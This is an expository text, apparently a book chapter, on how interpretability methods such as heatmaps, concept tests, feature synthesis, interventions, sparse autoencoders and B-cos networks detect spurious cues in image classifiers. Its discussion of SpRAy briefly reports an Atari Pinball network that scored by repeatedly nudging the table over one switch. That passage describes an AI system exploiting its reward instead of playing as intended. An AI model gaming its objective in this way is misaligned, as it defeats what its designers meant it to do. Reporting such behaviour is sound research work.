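Researchers shuffle tiles or remove colour to test properties they have already thought of. Someone checking a new network for spurious cues usually doesn't know what to test and hopes a visualisation will suggest it. This sometimes happens, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the padding cue in their aeroplane photographs.

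### Sorting heatmaps into groups

They found the padding with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a procedure that sorts heatmaps before anyone looks at them. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to make a heatmap for each photograph of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size and compares them. Spectral clustering then groups the similar ones.

The procedure also indicates how many groups there are. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between heatmaps from different pairs. In the simplest version of spectral clustering, the program builds the matrix

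$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1&-1&-0.05&-0.05\\-1&1.1&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.05&-0.05&1.1&-1\\-0.05&-0.05&-1&1.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry is one heatmap's total similarity to the other three, and the remaining entries are the pairwise similarities with a minus sign. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The first two are much smaller than the others, which indicates two groups. If all four heatmaps had been equally similar to one another, only the first eigenvalue would have been small.

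A person then looks at each group and works out what its heatmaps have in common. This is easier than judging heatmaps one at a time, because heat in the corner of a photograph looks like an accident unless it recurs in the same corner of many others. The copyright tag on the horse photographs produced two such groups.

Without any sorting, Lapuschkin and colleagues also found an unexpected strategy in a network that plays the Atari game *Pinball*. As training went on, the heatmaps stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers then watched the games and saw that the network scored by repeatedly nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over the same switch.

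These discoveries show that heatmaps can lead people to a cue that nobody suspected. However, the padding and the tag were easy cases for SpRAy, because both were in the images it analysed and appeared in much the same place each time. A small object that could appear anywhere would produce heat in different places from one heatmap to the next, so the heatmaps might not form a group. Nobody can say how many other cues SpRAy missed, because there is no full list of the cues that these networks use.

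### A tag, a stripe and a blur

To find out how often people miss a cue, researchers need networks whose cues they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such networks for three tasks: assigning X-rays of children's hands to five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying ten breeds of dog. In each task they added a cue to the training images of one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

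They checked by intervention that a network relied on the cue. Let $x$ be an image without the cue, $x^{c}$ the same image with the cue added, $\hat y$ the network's answer, and $j$ the class that had the cue in training. The spurious score is

$$P\big(\hat y(x^{c})=j\ \big|\ \hat y(x)\neq j\big).$$

For example, if a network assigns 200 clean X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 180 of these answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

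They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network in three ways.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | High similarity |
| Unknown cue | Both networks' maps of an image without the cue | Low similarity |
| False alarm | Both networks' maps of an image with the cue | Low similarity |

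The unknown-cue measure represents someone who has only clean images. If both networks produce the same map, that person can't use it to detect the cue. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the tag and the second is for the blur.

| Task and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
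|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, known cue | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Hands, unknown cue | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| Hands, false alarm | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| Knees, known cue | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Knees, unknown cue | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
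| Knees, false alarm | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.58 |
| Dogs, known cue | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.35 |
| Dogs, unknown cue | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| Dogs, false alarm | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

The spurious network's maps marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it, and the results for the stripes were similar. None of the methods marked the blur well, even though the researchers knew where to look. Guided backpropagation had the best score for the tag in every task but the worst for the blur on hands. It had also failed the weight-randomisation tests. A likely explanation for both results is that it mostly redraws sharp edges, which a tag has and a blurred background doesn't.

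The false-alarm results make the good scores for the tag less convincing. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the *normal* network's maps with the ideal map, which marks only the tag. For dogs, the gradient's similarity to the ideal was 0.76 with the normal network and 0.71 with the spurious one, so a viewer could not have told from heat on the tag which network relied on it. Clark and colleagues found the same problem with watermarks.

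The unknown-cue results are harder to interpret. The two networks' maps of clean images were only weakly similar, except with guided backpropagation. Low similarity should count in the methods' favour on this measure, but Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods fail when the cue is unknown. Their conclusion is reasonable in practice, because a person with one suspicious network has no normal network to compare it with, and a difference between two noisy maps doesn't suggest a hospital tag. The numbers alone are weaker evidence, though, since two normal networks might also produce dissimilar maps. Measuring the similarity between two normal networks' maps would give a useful baseline.

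### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation other than heatmaps. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with tags, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on these images from its activations on other images. The classifier's weights give a direction in the network's activation space, and TCAV measures whether moving in that direction raises the class score.

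TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results did not show that a network relied on any of the three cues. A user therefore has to think to test for the tag before TCAV can detect it.

A related method, ACE, proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

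The other kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the network's error for a test image. If the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too. But the user had to choose a test image with a tag and notice what it shared with the top-ranked images. Such rankings are often judged by the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share was higher for spurious networks, so a user who relied on it might gain confidence in a faulty network.

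### The study with 200 people

In a further experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend each of several dog-breed classification networks for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. One group received an explicit warning about possible spurious cues and the other did not. Some people saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or the ranking of training images, while a control group saw only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

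| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the explanations led people to reject the spurious network unless they had been warned, and even then only those who used TCAV rejected it. TCAV can only test a concept that someone has already named.

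The explanations were of some use. Among people who were not warned, those who saw any of the explanations gave the spurious network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these lower ratings as statistically significant. People with SmoothGrad or TCAV also preferred the normal network. But a one-point difference means little, since people in the control group who were warned rated the spurious network one point higher than the normal one. A rating of 3 is also just the middle of the scale, and a hospital that was equally unsure might still use the network.

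### When the image does not contain the cue

Visualisations can fail to reveal a cue to a person who has only clean images, which don't contain it. Occlusion, for example, always gives an absent tag a score of 0, because removing something that isn't there leaves the image unchanged.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network trained to distinguish sheep from cows. The researchers added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, but not to the test images. The network learned to use the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which gives no hint that the network had learned to use a red square.

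The empty corner mattered to the decision, since adding a red square there would probably have changed the answer to "sheep". A gradient map might therefore show some heat in the corner, but the viewer would still have to guess what was missing from it.

The researchers propose making heatmaps of training images instead. Their method first looks for training images that affect the network's weights in a similar way to the test image:

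$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big).$$

Here $L(z)$ is the network's error on a labelled image $z$, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is its gradient with respect to the weights. If the network had only two weights and the gradients for two images were (3, 4) and (4, 3), $S$ would be 24/25 = 0.96, and a small training step that lowered the error on one image would also lower it on the other. If the gradients were (3, 4) and (−4, 3), $S$ would be 0, and the step would barely change the error on the other image. The heatmap is the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image.

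For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap for one of them highlighted the square. When the researchers added the square to a larger share of the training images, the network relied on it more and the heatmaps highlighted it more strongly.

They also tested the heatmaps on CIFAR-10. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the average colour, trained the network on this image for one step and measured the change in error on the test image. The error fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. There was no reliable difference with 70% of the pixels. The heatmaps therefore identify pixels that affect what the network learns, at least over a single step.

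This solves the problem of the absent cue only for someone who has the training images. In the sheep example, that person might not need the method, because a red square on one sheep after another is easy to notice. The researchers also didn't test whether people who didn't know about the square could find it. The method would be more useful for a cue that looks like a normal part of the scene, because the heatmap could draw attention to it when people would otherwise ignore it.

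### Twelve planted cues

Activation maximisation synthesises images, so it can in principle draw the red square without needing an existing image that contains it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 12 planted cues. Four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the image as "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin, which led to "ice cream". Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which led to "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles produced the planted label in 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects in 31% to 43%.

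Casper and colleagues first tested heatmaps on an easier task. They used 16 methods to make maps of 100 images that each contained one of the pasted pictures, and measured the correlation between each map and the picture's true position. They did this for the ResNet-50 and for a VGG-19 with the same pasted cues. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, though five other methods, including the plain gradient, beat it slightly on average. This test may slightly underrate the heatmaps, because if a network recognised the smiley face by its eyes alone, a faithful map would miss the rest of the face. Even so, a method that barely beats an edge detector when the cue is in the image is unlikely to help people find a cue they don't know about.

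Each of nine synthesis methods then produced ten pictures for each cue. For every method, 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the cue from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

| Method | How it makes the pictures | People's success |
|---|---|---|
| Class unit, CPPN | Maximises the class score; a small network draws the image | Among the best |
| Class unit, Fourier | Maximises the class score by adjusting waves | Among the worst |
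| Inner units, CPPN | Maximises ten units that strongly raise the class score | Worse than the class unit |
| Inner units, Fourier | The same units, by adjusting waves | Among the worst |
| TABOR | Searches for a small pattern that triggers the class | Among the worst |
| Adversarial patch | Optimises the pixels of a patch pasted into other photographs | In between |
| RFLA-Perturb | Adjusts an image generator to draw such a patch | Among the best |
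| RFLA-Gen | Retrains the generator to draw many such patches | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Finds real images whose activations resemble those of such patches | Among the best |

No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none was generally successful for the styles. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods together worked slightly better than the best single method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

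Ordinary feature visualisation can miss the cue. The network still recognises real bullfrogs, so a picture that maximises "bullfrog" can show just a frog. The patch methods instead look for a patch that makes the network classify a photograph of another subject as a bullfrog. This comes closer to the definition of a decision cue, because the search changes part of an image and keeps what changes the answer. That probably helps to explain why three of these methods were among the best.

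Answering the questions was also easier than discovering a cue in practice, because people chose from eight options and could recognise a fork in a vague picture without having to think of forks themselves. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted cues unusually strongly, so natural cues may be harder to find.

### Four secret cues

The network also had four object cues that the researchers kept secret for a public competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Entrants knew which class each cue led to, but had to name the cue without a list of options.

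| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) |

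Finding the secret cues is better evidence of discovery than the multiple-choice test. Two entries found all four, although the cues were fairly weak. The chair, for example, produced the answer "salmon" in only 17.6% of test images. RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and others, also beat the previous record of 49% on the original 12 cues. Prototype Generation, a form of activation maximisation with a weak prior, found three of the secret cues. Its developers had changed the objective because maximising the class score alone tended to hide the planted cues behind the class's normal features.

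But both entries that found all four cues compared the altered network with a normal one, which an ordinary user lacks. If a network learned a hospital tag from real X-rays, for example, there may be no normal version to compare it with. TextCAVs works like TCAV but needs only the name of a concept, which it turns into a direction in the network's activations using CLIP. It then ranks a long list of names by how much more sensitive the altered network is to them than the normal one. RFLA-Gen2 chose its patches by comparing the two networks' predictions.

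The entrants also knew that a cue existed, which class it affected and that it was an everyday object. No entry solved the problem of styles. Casper and colleagues suggest that styles may be too hard to interpret with current methods, or that the people in the tests could not recognise them.

### Describing a cue in words

People outside a company often have no access to a network's weights or training images. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, propose a method that uses only the network's output probabilities. It searches for a short description instead of an image.

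The search starts with a general prompt such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws it, and the network under study gives the probability of the chosen class. The program compares this probability with a running average to check whether the last change helped, and with a fixed threshold to decide how large the next change should be. One language model turns this information into advice, and another uses the advice to rewrite the prompt in at most 20 words. The search can run for 1,000 steps, each taking about 15 seconds on two powerful graphics processors. When a prompt does well, the program also generates a separate image for each of its main words and keeps the five words whose images get the highest probabilities.

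Carnemolla and colleagues checked the five words for 30 ImageNet classes against the class name, against frequent words in automatic captions of 100 training images, and against validation photographs. In the table, the first number is for a ResNet-50 and the second for a vision transformer. Higher numbers mean closer agreement.

| Method | What it needs | Class name | Training captions | Validation photographs |
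|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and images | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | Nothing | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

UNBOX does well for a method with so little access, but these checks do not show that it finds spurious cues. Comparing its answers with class names even penalises it for finding one. For "snorkel", the ResNet-50 responded to generated pictures of water, waves and sea animals, so "water" would be a useful answer, but it would score lower than "snorkel". Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge this. The other two comparisons measure what the photographs contain, whether or not the network uses it.

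A fourth check, closer to the question, used the Waterbirds dataset, where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Ordinary networks trained on it learn to use the background. UNBOX produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used such words to find training images that probably went against the usual pattern, then retrained the network to do better on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% that the same kind of training reached with the correct group labels. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.0%.

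The words were therefore useful for correcting a bias, but they may have come from the image generator rather than the network. For this task, a separate model described the successful generated images, and the program counted the most frequent descriptions. An image generator tends to draw ducks on water and sparrows on branches, so the same words might appear for a network that ignored the background. A simple control would be to repeat the search on the retrained network and check whether "water" disappeared. Carnemolla and colleagues list human validation among their contributions but report no results from it, so it is unclear whether people could use the words to identify a cue.

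The method also has trouble with cues that are hard to describe. Many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys show dense leaves with subtle textures, and for this class the search went back and forth without settling on a good description. A background blur is easier to describe, but the language models would have to propose it, and the image generator would have to draw it accurately enough for the network to respond.

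## What test shows that a network uses a cue?

A heatmap, a synthetic picture or a word such as "water" can suggest a cue that a network doesn't use. To test the suggestion, a researcher has to turn it into a prediction that could be false. Suppose a heatmap of a chest X-ray highlights the hospital tag. The researcher could predict that removing the tag will lower the pneumonia score, and that adding it to an X-ray of healthy lungs will raise the score. These predictions can be tested, whereas "the network looks at the tag" is too vague. This test changes one named cue, while a deletion test removes whichever pixels the heatmap scores highest.

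The table below uses invented numbers for six networks. All six give an average pneumonia score of 0.90 to pneumonia X-rays with the tag and 0.10 to healthy X-rays without it, and they diagnose pneumonia if the score is above 0.5. "Removed" means that the tester filled in the area to match its surroundings. The neutral patch is a plain grey rectangle of the same size in the same place.

| Tag removed | Neutral patch instead of tag | Tag pasted into healthy X-ray | Conclusion |
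|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.75 | The tag is a decision cue |
| 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.11 | No sign that the network uses the tag |
| 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.72 | The tag is a cue, but other evidence can replace it |
| 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.13 | The tag matters only together with something else in the pneumonia X-rays |
| 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.74 | A rectangle is enough, so the lettering is not the cue |
| 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.12 | The grey patch itself lowers the score, and the tag is not a cue |

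No single edit separates all these cases. Covering the tag with a grey patch lowers the score to between 0.32 and 0.40 in three of the networks, although the tag is a cue by itself in only one of them. A test that only removes the tag would miss it in the network where other evidence can replace it. It therefore helped that Lapuschkin and colleagues both cut the copyright tag out of a horse photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari.

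The tester should also count how many decisions changed, because an average score doesn't show this. An average of 0.30 could mean that every score fell to 0.30, or that a third stayed at 0.90 and the rest fell to zero.

### Coloured patches on cats and dogs

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) changed one property of a cue and left the rest in place. They trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. During training, each cat image had a 90% chance of getting a red patch, and each dog image had a 90% chance of getting a blue one.

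The network classified 96.5% of the normal test images correctly. When the researchers chose the patch colours at random, accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing. The patches were still there, so this is good evidence that their colour was the cue. The result also suggests that the network had learned very little about the animals. Some images now had a misleading red or blue patch, but the network could have used the animal to classify images with other patch colours, such as green or cyan. Because the researchers never removed the patches, the experiment doesn't show how the network would classify an ordinary photograph.

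Kroeger and Bindschaedler used this network to test a new kind of explanation. They ran 10,000 images through it, recorded the activations at four layers, and used k-means to sort each layer's activations into two or three clusters. An image's cluster path is the list of clusters it falls into, one per layer. Nearly all the images followed one of three paths.

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
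|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The animals with the "wrong" colour are the most informative. The path for blue patches includes 52 cats, and at least 50 of them had a blue patch, since only two images on that path lacked one. The path these cats took through the network matched the patch rather than the animal.

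Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that the paths show correlations and not causes, so the evidence that the network used the colour is the fall in accuracy. A second experiment, on hair colour in celebrity photographs, has no such test. One path for grey hair contained men in formal suits with dark grey hair, and the researchers concluded that clothing and hair shade very likely guided a wrong answer in this group. That is plausible, but grey-haired men may simply wear suits more often in these photographs. Editing the suit into a T-shirt and running the network again would test whether the clothing affected the answer.

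### Silencing part of a network

Researchers can also intervene on the network itself. The simplest way is to silence a unit by setting its activation to zero, then check which answers change. If silencing a unit lowers the pneumonia score for X-rays with a tag but not for those without one, the unit probably carries information about the tag that the network uses in its decision.

A concept may be spread over several units. In that case one can remove a direction in the layer's activations, such as the one that TCAV finds. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the rest of the network receives

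$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

This removes everything that lies along $v$, including any part of another concept that points partly the same way.

A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions, without examples of a concept. A common version turns a layer's activations $x$ into the sparse list of features $z$, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

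TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the constants $b$ to make the rebuilt activations $\hat x$ match $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Ablating a feature, or switching it off, means subtracting its contribution from $x$.

Ablating a feature can give a different result from removing its direction. Suppose a layer has two units, and an image activates a "wheel" feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and a "graffiti" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. The units' activations are then (4.2, 1.6). Ablating "graffiti" leaves (3, 0), which is the wheel feature's contribution. Removing the whole graffiti direction leaves (1.92, −1.44), because the two directions overlap and part of the wheel's contribution is removed too. Ablation is more precise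 here only if the autoencoder has divided the activations correctly.

### Graffiti on freight cars

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports an ablation of this kind in vision transformers, so it is only indirect evidence about convolutional networks. At every layer, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its output. They then estimated how strongly each resulting feature affects the class score through features in the next layer. This gives a circuit, a small set of linked features that accounts for much of the score.

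For a photograph of a freight car, the circuit led from features for graffiti, containers and wheels to one for "freight car". Many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti, so the model had apparently learned to treat it as evidence. The researchers silenced the graffiti feature and one suspicious feature for each of six other classes, choosing each feature from the circuit of a single image.

They then tested how well the model distinguished photographs of the real object from photographs that contain only the spurious cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the real object gets the higher score. Silencing the features raised the average AUC over the classes from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. The gain is good evidence that the silenced features had raised scores for the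 wrong reason, although the averages do not show how much of it came from graffiti.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. But the seven classes make up only 0.7% of the test images, so overall accuracy would hardly change even if the model had become noticeably worse at recognising freight cars. Accuracy on the seven classes alone would be more informative.

The same work shows why ablations need a baseline: much of their effect can come from disturbing the network, whichever features are silenced. The researchers silenced a circuit's features in one layer by fixing them at their median activations, then measured the effect on the circuit's features in later layers. In one of the transformers they tested, the activations of the later features fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% in circuits made of randomly chosen features.

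### Curve detectors

The most thorough check of what feature visualisations suggest concerns ten units in an early layer of GoogLeNet. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) claims that each unit responds to curves at a particular angle, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven lines of evidence for this.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimising an image for any of these units produces curves |
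| Photographs from ImageNet | Strong activations come from curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones from less perfect curves |
| Drawn curves | The units respond to the right angle whatever the background, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | As a photograph turns, one unit stops responding and the next one starts |
| Weights from earlier layers | The strongest connections come from simpler line and curve detectors, arranged along the curve |
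| Weights to later layers | Units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the output |
| Hand-built replacement | Units with weights that the researchers set by hand respond in much the same way |

The last test is the most demanding, because writing the weights by hand requires a definite idea of how the units work. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by much of the same team, compares hand-built and learned units on drawn curves, and finds that the hand-built ones approximate the learned ones over a range of angles and radii. Units built from a wrong account would probably not have matched this well.

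The synthetic pictures suggested that one of the units, number 379, responds to curves, and the drawn curves confirmed this, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The photographs alone might have suggested a clock detector, because many of those that most strongly activate the unit show clocks. The synthetic pictures also showed short lines at right angles to the curve, a preference the researchers call "combing" and cannot yet explain. It would have been hard to think of testing for this without the pictures.

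The pictures still showed the same kind of curve when the researchers rewarded differences between them, so a second, equally strong preference is unlikely. But pictures made to maximise activation reveal little about what activates the unit weakly. To study weaker activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated unit 379. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Weak activations are far more common, and many came from photographs in which he had seen no curve.

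Cammarata and colleagues then weighted each activation by its size and how often it occurs, and found that curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's total output. They attribute most of the rest to noise and to curves too faint for a person to notice. They support this with pictures of what activated the unit in each photograph, and many of these pictures show a faint curve. I would not treat the pictures as independent evidence, because they are built from the responses of earlier units, many of which respond to lines and curves themselves. The claim is very well supported for strong activations and less certain for weak ones.

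All this evidence concerns what the units respond to. To show that an answer such as "clock" depends on curves, one would still have to change the curves in the image or silence the units and see whether the answer changed. Gathering the evidence was also slow. The researchers expected the study to take a week, but it took months for ten units, although they say they had understood the basics at first glance.

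### What can mislead an intervention

Unnatural edits are the most obvious problem, as in deletion tests, because a network may respond to the sharp edges of a grey rectangle. Units can be very sensitive to small changes. In the curve detectors, barely visible changes to a drawn curve altered activations by several standard deviations. A tester can reduce the risk by removing the cue in several ways and by making the same edit elsewhere in the image. If a grey patch on an empty corner lowers the score as much as one on the tag, the test doesn't show whether the network uses the tag.

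The same problem arises inside a network. If a unit's activation is normally between 3 and 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training. Using the median activation instead, as in the circuit tests, keeps the input closer to normal.

Cues can also substitute for each other, which is how occlusion can miss both wheels of a bicycle. If either a tag or a shadow on the lung is enough for a diagnosis of pneumonia, and an X-ray has both, removing only one leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Pasting the tag into a healthy X-ray avoids this problem, because there is no shadow to substitute for it. Silencing one of two units that carry the same information can also leave the decision unchanged.

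Finally, a unit can have several roles. One unit in GoogLeNet responds to both cats and cars, so if silencing it lowered the score for "sports car", this would not show that the network uses cat-like features to recognise cars. Olah and colleagues point out in *Zoom In* that a connection between two units with five roles each would have 25 possible relationships behind it.

Sparse autoencoders may help separate such roles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on early layers of GoogLeNet. The ten curve units miss some angles, and other units in the layer respond to curves at two very different angles. Gorton found single-curve features at several of the missing angles. One double-curve unit split mainly into three features: two that each responded to a single curve and one that still responded to both.

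The leftover double feature could be a real property of the network or a failure of the autoencoder. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the double feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger, which suggests that the autoencoder was at fault. The features also depend on a setting that the researcher chooses, so an ablation might give a different result with a different autoencoder. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples, not a systematic test.

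### Networks built to show their evidence

Another approach is to build a network whose output is easy to divide among the pixels. BagNets do this, but they cannot use the layout of the whole image. B-cos networks keep the usual architectures and change the calculation in each unit. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, define the new unit as

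$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{\top}x\;\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat w$ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. Suppose the input has length 10 and lies at 60 degrees to the weights, so the cosine is 0.5. The ordinary sum is 5, but with $B=2$ the output is only 2.5. If input and weights point the same way, both give 10. Training for high outputs therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task.

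For any given image, the whole network reduces to

$$f(x)=W(x)\,x.$$

In a B-cos convolutional network, each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight in $W(x)$, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. An ordinary ReLU network's score can also be written as a weighted sum of pixels for each image, but only by adding a constant that belongs to no pixel. When Böhle and colleagues put such constants back into some small networks, the constants accounted for most of the difference between the top two class scores, which a heatmap would not have shown.

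The change reduces accuracy somewhat. *B-cos Networks* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% to 92.4% as $B$ rose from 1.25 to 2.5, while the explanations located objects better. The table gives ImageNet results from the later work.

| Network | Accuracy with B-cos | Difference from ordinary version, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 |
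| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% | −2.0 |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 80.2% | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, longer training | 79.7% | −4.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 |

Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from removing the constants. With the shorter training, nine of eleven B-cos networks were more accurate than ordinary networks trained without constants. Böhle and colleagues expect ConvNeXt's larger drops in accuracy to shrink with tuning, since the longer training schedule was designed for ordinary ConvNeXts.

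The test of the explanations joined nine photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right photograph. A map that spread the evidence evenly would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%, compared with about 57% for integrated gradients on the same network and about 27% for integrated gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. The B-cos explanations locate evidence much better, but the test doesn't show whether that evidence is an animal's shape, its fur or a watermark on its photograph.

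Exact contributions can still be hard to interpret. Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image to raise the score of every class, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. If the edges add 10 to every class and a cat's face subtracts 9 from every class except "cat", the network classifies the image as "cat", but the explanation of the "cat" score shows only the edges. Böhle and colleagues corrected this by changing the training targets to favour positive evidence from the object.

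A contribution also doesn't show how the output would change if the evidence were missing, because the weights in $W(x)$ change with the image. For example, a single unit with $B=2$, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4) has an output of 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. If we set the second input to zero, the weighted sum falls to 1.8 and the cosine to 0.6, so the output, their product, is 1.08. Removing an input with a contribution of 3.2 therefore lowers the output by 3.92. Even with a B-cos network, one has to edit the image to find out whether a decision depends on a cue.

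Training such networks from scratch takes a lot of computation, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing ones. It treats an ordinary network as a B-cos network that has $B=1$ and added constants, then removes the constants, raises $B$ to 2 and trains the network further. Reaching the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch was 4.7 times faster with this method for DenseNet-121 and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. The paper also converts CLIP. *B-cos LM* (2025) extends the conversion to language models, where its explanations scored well above those of other methods on tests that remove or keep the most important words.

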